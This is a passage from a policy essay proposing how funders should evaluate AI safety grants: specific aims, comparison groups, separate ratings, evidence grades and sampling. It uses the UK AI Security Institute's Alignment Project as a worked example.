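| Before | Forecast the chance of the same result without the intervention | Proposal |
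| Before | Name the comparison | Recommended in British government |
| Before | Fix a review date, usually some time after the end | Proposal |
| During | Log every change of aim and keep the old wording | In use at the World Bank, which scores projects against both |
| After | Have someone without a stake check the result | In use at development lenders |
| After | Rate the aim, the causal contribution and the value separately | Proposal |
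| After | Grade the evidence behind each rating | Adapted from published scales |
| After | Allow "cannot be determined" as a result | Proposal |

### Before and during

An aim should be specific enough that a stranger could tell whether it was met. "Improve tests for sandbagging" is too vague, but "three of the five leading developers run the test before each release by 1 June 2028" is clear. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) scores each proposed project from 0 to 10 on how well someone could evaluate it later, and only projects that score at least 5 can go to its board. A research funder could have a similar rule, though it should accept modest aims. Researchers often can't promise a particular finding, but they can say which question they expect to answer.

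Staff should forecast the outcome with and without the intervention. If they think there is a 70% chance that three developers will adopt a sandbagging test with the grant and a 65% chance that they will without it, they have little reason to make the grant.

The comparison might be a group of rejected applicants or a company's earlier plans, and it is much easier to arrange at the start. The UK government describes a case in which evaluators of a programme for troubled families needed records from several departments and local authorities, and agreeing how to share them took two years. A safety funder could avoid much of this delay by asking all applicants for permission to follow them up, whether or not they get a grant.

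Aims will still change. At four of the five lenders, the board has to approve substantial changes to a project's objectives, while the World Bank usually leaves this to managers. A small funder could just log the date, the reason and the new wording, and keep the old wording.

Monitoring should cover outcomes as well as spending. The IDB identifies troubled projects by looking at delays, cost overruns and how quickly it pays out the money. According to Figueroa and colleagues, its evaluation office found that these measures were a poor guide to projects' final ratings. A safety grant can similarly be on time and on budget while no developer is interested in the result.

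### Three separate ratings

At the end, the reviewer rates whether the intervention met its aim, how much it contributed to the result, and whether it was worth the resources it used. The last rating includes unplanned benefits and harms.

The five lenders combine their criteria into one overall rating, but averages can hide serious problems. The African Development Bank stopped averaging its scores for project design because a project could get an acceptable average despite being very weak in one or two areas. A safety measure shouldn't get a middling grade when its aim was met but the measure had no effect, because that grade would hide both facts.

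Sometimes the reviewer won't know whether an intervention achieved its aims. The World Bank lowers a project's rating when evidence is missing. The Asian Development Bank lets evaluators rate effectiveness from outputs alone if they can give a credible reason to expect the outcomes to follow. Both approaches reach a verdict about the project when evidence is lacking, so it seems better to let reviewers answer "cannot be determined".

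A grantee with bad results might prefer a verdict of "unknown", so the reviewer should record which evidence was missing and whether the grantee had agreed to provide it. The funder should also include unknown cases in its totals. If 9 of 20 grants met their aims, 5 missed them and 6 are unknown, the success rate is between 45% and 75%. Leaving out the unknown cases would give 64%, which is misleadingly exact.

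### Five grades of evidence

*Standards of Evidence for Impact Investing*, by Puttick and Ludlow, describes a five-level scale that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, created for a fund that invests in social ventures. At level 1, a venture only has to give a logical reason why its product should help. At level 2, it has data that show a change among its users, though Nesta warns that such data can't confirm what caused the change. Level 3 requires a control group or another well-justified method, level 4 an independent evaluation, and level 5 evidence that the product would also work elsewhere. The top two levels also cover things like production costs and manuals, which matter to an investor but are little help in judging whether a research grant achieved anything.

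GRADE, a system many health organisations use to rate evidence, has four levels of confidence, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the level for problems such as biased methods or too few patients, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

Neither scale is designed for a single event, such as one company's decision to adopt a test. The UK government recommends methods such as process tracing when there is no suitable comparison group, so the scale below has a separate grade for evidence from such methods.

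| Grade | Evidence | What the reviewer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An account by the people who did or funded the work | They report that this happened |
| 2 | Records or users' accounts checked by someone without a stake | This happened |
| 3 | Evidence about the case, tested against named rival explanations | The intervention probably contributed, usually without a figure |
| 4 | A comparison with similar people, projects or organisations | It caused roughly this much, if the groups were otherwise alike |
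| 5 | Random assignment, with few missing results | It caused about this much under these conditions |

Each grade applies to a claim, not to a whole project. Grade 2 is enough to show that three developers run a test, but a claim that the grant caused them to run it normally needs grade 3 or higher. The UK government allows an exception when nothing else could have produced the change. For instance, if a project brings water to a village, an evaluator can credit it with the time people save on fetching water. This exception will rarely apply in AI safety, where several groups often work on the same problem.

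The grade for value can't be higher than the grade for causal contribution, because an intervention's value depends on what it caused. The reviewer should also lower the grade for serious flaws, as in GRADE. For example, in the experiment on teams of AI agents, the setup that lost most of its runs wouldn't deserve a 5, despite the random assignment.

Nesta treats independence as a step above having a control group, but a company can run an excellent experiment on its own safeguard. It seems clearer to keep the grade and add a label showing who ran the experiment, such as "grade 5, self-run". Companies can reach grade 5 quite easily for technical measures by randomly assigning test attacks to a model with or without a safeguard. The claim would cover only those attacks, not the ones people try a year later.

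A reviewer of the sandbagging grant might conclude that it met its aim (grade 2) and caused one of the three adoptions (grade 3). If the funder had valued one extra adoption at £500,000, the reviewer could also conclude that the grant was just worth its cost (grade 3). Without better evidence about the test itself, the reviewer would have to rate whether the adoption made anyone safer as "cannot be determined".

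### How much to check

Every grant should have a short form that records the original aim, the result, any changes, any unplanned effects, and the name of someone outside the project who can confirm the result. Only the largest grants and a random sample of the rest need a full review.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants totalling £10 million. It collects a short form for every grant and fully reviews the 10 largest and a random 10 of the other 90. If a short form costs £200 of staff time and a full review costs £9,000, the total is £200,000, or 2% of the grants. The UK government sets no standard percentage to spend on evaluation, but it gives four reasons to spend more: a high profile, high uncertainty or risk, high cost, and a lot to learn. A funder could review a few more grants for these reasons, as long as it keeps them out of the random sample when it estimates a success rate.

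Even the random sample will give only a rough success rate. If 4 of the 10 grants met their aims, the true share among all 90 could be from about 15% to 70%. The sample is more useful for checking the short forms. If reviewers overturn 5 of the 10 forms, the funder shouldn't publish a success rate based on the others. The funder should draw the sample only after all the forms are in, so that every grantee has a reason to be accurate.

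The development lenders check far more. Four of the five validate every final report, and the fifth, the African Development Bank, validates at least 65%. But a single World Bank loan can be larger than a safety funder's entire budget.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project would be a good place to try the standard, because the fund is large and many of its projects are probably still running. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a Canadian partner announced its four projects on 19 February 2026.

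An evaluator would first need a list of the awards. The institute announced that £27 million was available in total, but it now says it awarded more than that in the first round. If these 60 projects received the full £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

The fund's overall aim of safe and beneficial AI is too broad to check, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives more specific aims. The fund was meant to accelerate alignment research and increase the scale and diversity of ideas, partly by attracting researchers who had never considered the subject. Applicants had to show that their research would be "actionable", with clear outputs and a plan for getting people to use them. The thresholds in this table are only examples.

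| Part of the aim | Indicator and threshold | Comparison | Review date | Best likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate research | At least 45 of the 60 projects have published their main result, even if it is negative | The 41 shortlisted projects that got no grant | 1 February 2029 | 4 |
| Attract new researchers | At least half of the lead researchers who were new to alignment still work on it | New researchers among the 41 | 1 August 2029 | 4 |
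| Produce usable results | Outside organisations have used at least 6 results in decisions about training, testing or releasing a model | Those organisations' plans from before the project | 1 August 2029 | 3 |
| Make advanced AI safe and beneficial | None available yet | None | None | Cannot be determined |

The review dates depend on how long the projects last. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most of them. If the last one started by August 2026, it should end by August 2028. That leaves six months for publication and a year for others to use the results. Funded and unfunded projects need the same review dates, because an unfunded project has no official end.

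Suppose that by February 2029, 80% of the funded projects have published their main result, compared with 40% of the unfunded ones. The grants would then account for about 24 extra published results, at about £1.1 million each. With groups this small, chance alone widens the estimate to between about 13 and 35 extra results, or £2.1 million to £0.8 million each.

This comparison probably overstates the fund's effect, since the institute picked the proposals it thought were best. An evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked funded proposals with the highest-ranked unfunded ones, but each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single ranking. The 41 unfunded applicants also got several weeks of advice from the institute's experts, so the comparison measures the effect of the grants and later support, not of the whole programme.

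Some unfunded projects may have found money elsewhere. An analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at around $12 million, less than the new fund had at its launch. That suggests many of the 41 had few alternatives, though the evaluator could ask them. If an unfunded project publishes a year later than it would have with a grant, the fund should get credit for that year, because one of its aims was to accelerate research.

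The comparison group is too small to show whether the grants led to more practical use. If outside organisations used 6 of the 60 funded results and 2 of the 41 unfunded ones, chance could easily explain the difference. The evaluator would have to trace each case separately.

The project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the UK AISI website. These companies are also among the most likely users of the research, and they could make the fund look successful by adopting something trivial, so the third indicator requires a result to have played a part in an actual decision. The evaluator should also be financially independent of the backers.

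Much of the reporting system already exists. Grantees report on milestones, usually have monthly calls with an expert from the institute, and submit a final report. But the Alignment Project's own team then decides whether each grantee achieved the agreed outcomes. The institute kept these experts off the panel that chose the grantees, to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". For the same reason, the institute should have someone outside the team check the final reports.

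Individual projects need their own aims. One team at Stanford is testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and hopes it will make the results of training easier to predict and steer. A checkable aim would state the model's size, how accurate the predictions should be, and which existing optimiser to compare it with. The team will also study whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance, so a reviewer should check whether the work mostly helped companies build more capable models. That unplanned effect could outweigh the benefits.

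In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round of the programme would open that summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. There may be a good reason, which the institute could give in a change log. If it does run another round, it could use a lottery to choose among proposals that its reviewers can't rank against each other, which would make grade 5 possible.

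The grants have already begun, so it is too late to set thresholds in advance. The grant agreements may contain targets for individual projects, which the institute could publish. It could also set thresholds for the whole programme now, if it records the actual date on which it set them. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) recommends publishing evaluation plans in advance where this is proportionate, and the government has a registry for them.

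### Gaming and easy aims

One objection is that people will work towards the measure instead of the goal. This has happened at the lenders, where staff told Figueroa and colleagues that managers take performance targets seriously, but that targets can lead to overly optimistic reports and ratings.

Two of the lenders try to encourage staff to report problems honestly. When the gap between staff ratings and independent ones in a country becomes too large, the World Bank puts a warning flag on all its active projects there. The International Fund for Agricultural Development gives troubled projects more money for supervision, so admitting a problem can bring help. A safety funder could do the same, and could also avoid setting its staff a target for the share of grants that succeed.

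Forecasts also reveal when aims are too easy. If a funder gives nearly all its grants a 95% chance of success and 95% of them succeed, its forecasts were accurate, but its aims were probably too easy.

None of this helps much when a measure is easy to raise and has little to do with safety. Researchers can raise their paper count by splitting one paper into three, and companies can train models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A funder shouldn't use such measures as aims.

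### Grants that will probably fail

Reviews could also make funders too cautious, which would be harmful if most of the value comes from a few great successes. Puttick and Ludlow took this worry seriously. Nesta's fund asked new ventures only for a logical argument, expected more evidence as they grew, and was willing to pay for the evaluations. But Puttick and Ludlow were writing just after the fund launched, so they couldn't yet say whether these demands had put anyone off.

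A funder can protect risky grants by recording low forecasts for them, so that a failure is no surprise. The UK government spends proportionately more on evaluating pilots and new policies than on evaluating routine ones. Risky grants also deserve proportionately more evaluation, since there is more to learn from them.

Still, the objection is partly right. If a funder makes 50 grants, each with an independent 2% chance of an enormous success, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a portfolio is equally likely to have these odds or no chance of success. After 50 failures, the reviewer should still think there is a 27% chance that it had these odds. A review of one portfolio can show whether researchers did the work they promised, but not whether such long shots were worth funding.

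A random sample of 5 of the 50 grants would also have a 90% chance of missing the one great success. The funder should therefore ask every grantee for their most important result and fully review any very large claim, while keeping those reviews separate from the random sample.

### Secret findings

Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to bypass a safeguard. The UK government says evaluations should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", and the Alignment Project decides case by case whether to restrict publication.

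Even when research is secret, a funder could record its aim with a date by giving it to a trusted outsider before the work starts. A reviewer with security clearance could then examine the result, and the funder could publish only the ratings and grades. The published version should state that the evidence is secret. Someone other than the people under review should decide what to withhold, because the withheld evidence may be less flattering than what is published, as METR found with Anthropic's risk report.

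The public would still have to trust the reviewer, so funders and companies should withhold evidence only when publishing it would be dangerous, not to avoid embarrassment.

### Keeping up with AI

By 2029, the models that researchers studied in 2026 may be long out of use. The British government is trying to make evaluation faster. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a move towards "learning how to improve in real-time". One method, Test and Learn, is to try parts of an intervention on a small scale and change them as results come in. But the government says this doesn't replace a proper evaluation of the finished intervention.

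For the sandbagging test, the researchers could show a prototype to two developers after three months and ask what would stop them from using it. If the developers say the test takes three weeks to run, the researchers can fix that before the grant ends. Finding out whether anyone adopted the test would still require a later review.

AI could speed up the reviews too, for example by searching for outside uses of all 60 projects in the Alignment Project. The UK government's new guidance allows AI in evaluation but requires human oversight and disclosure. If the AI model comes from one of the fund's backers, a person should check a sample of the results it dismissed as well as those it found.

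The objection is strongest when someone has to decide before any results exist. A company can't wait until 2029 to choose how to train next year's model. But some findings stay useful after a particular model is replaced, such as whether grantees' reports are accurate and how many projects go ahead without a grant.

### Small funders

Someone who makes five £20,000 grants a year can't pay for full reviews. At the rates above, 2% of the budget is £2,000. Five short forms would take £1,000 of that, leaving £1,000, a ninth of the cost of a full review.

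Nine such funders could share one full review a year. They would need to use the same form, and an outsider should choose the grant at random from all 45. The UK government similarly recommends that funds supporting many separate projects use common measures as far as possible. It also notes that collecting new data is often a large part of the cost, so funders can save money by adding a few questions to the reports they already ask for.

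One shared review a year won't show any of the nine funders whether its own grants work, so that part of the objection stands for a small funder. But a small funder can still afford to write down each grant's aim before paying and ask one outsider afterwards whether the aim was met.
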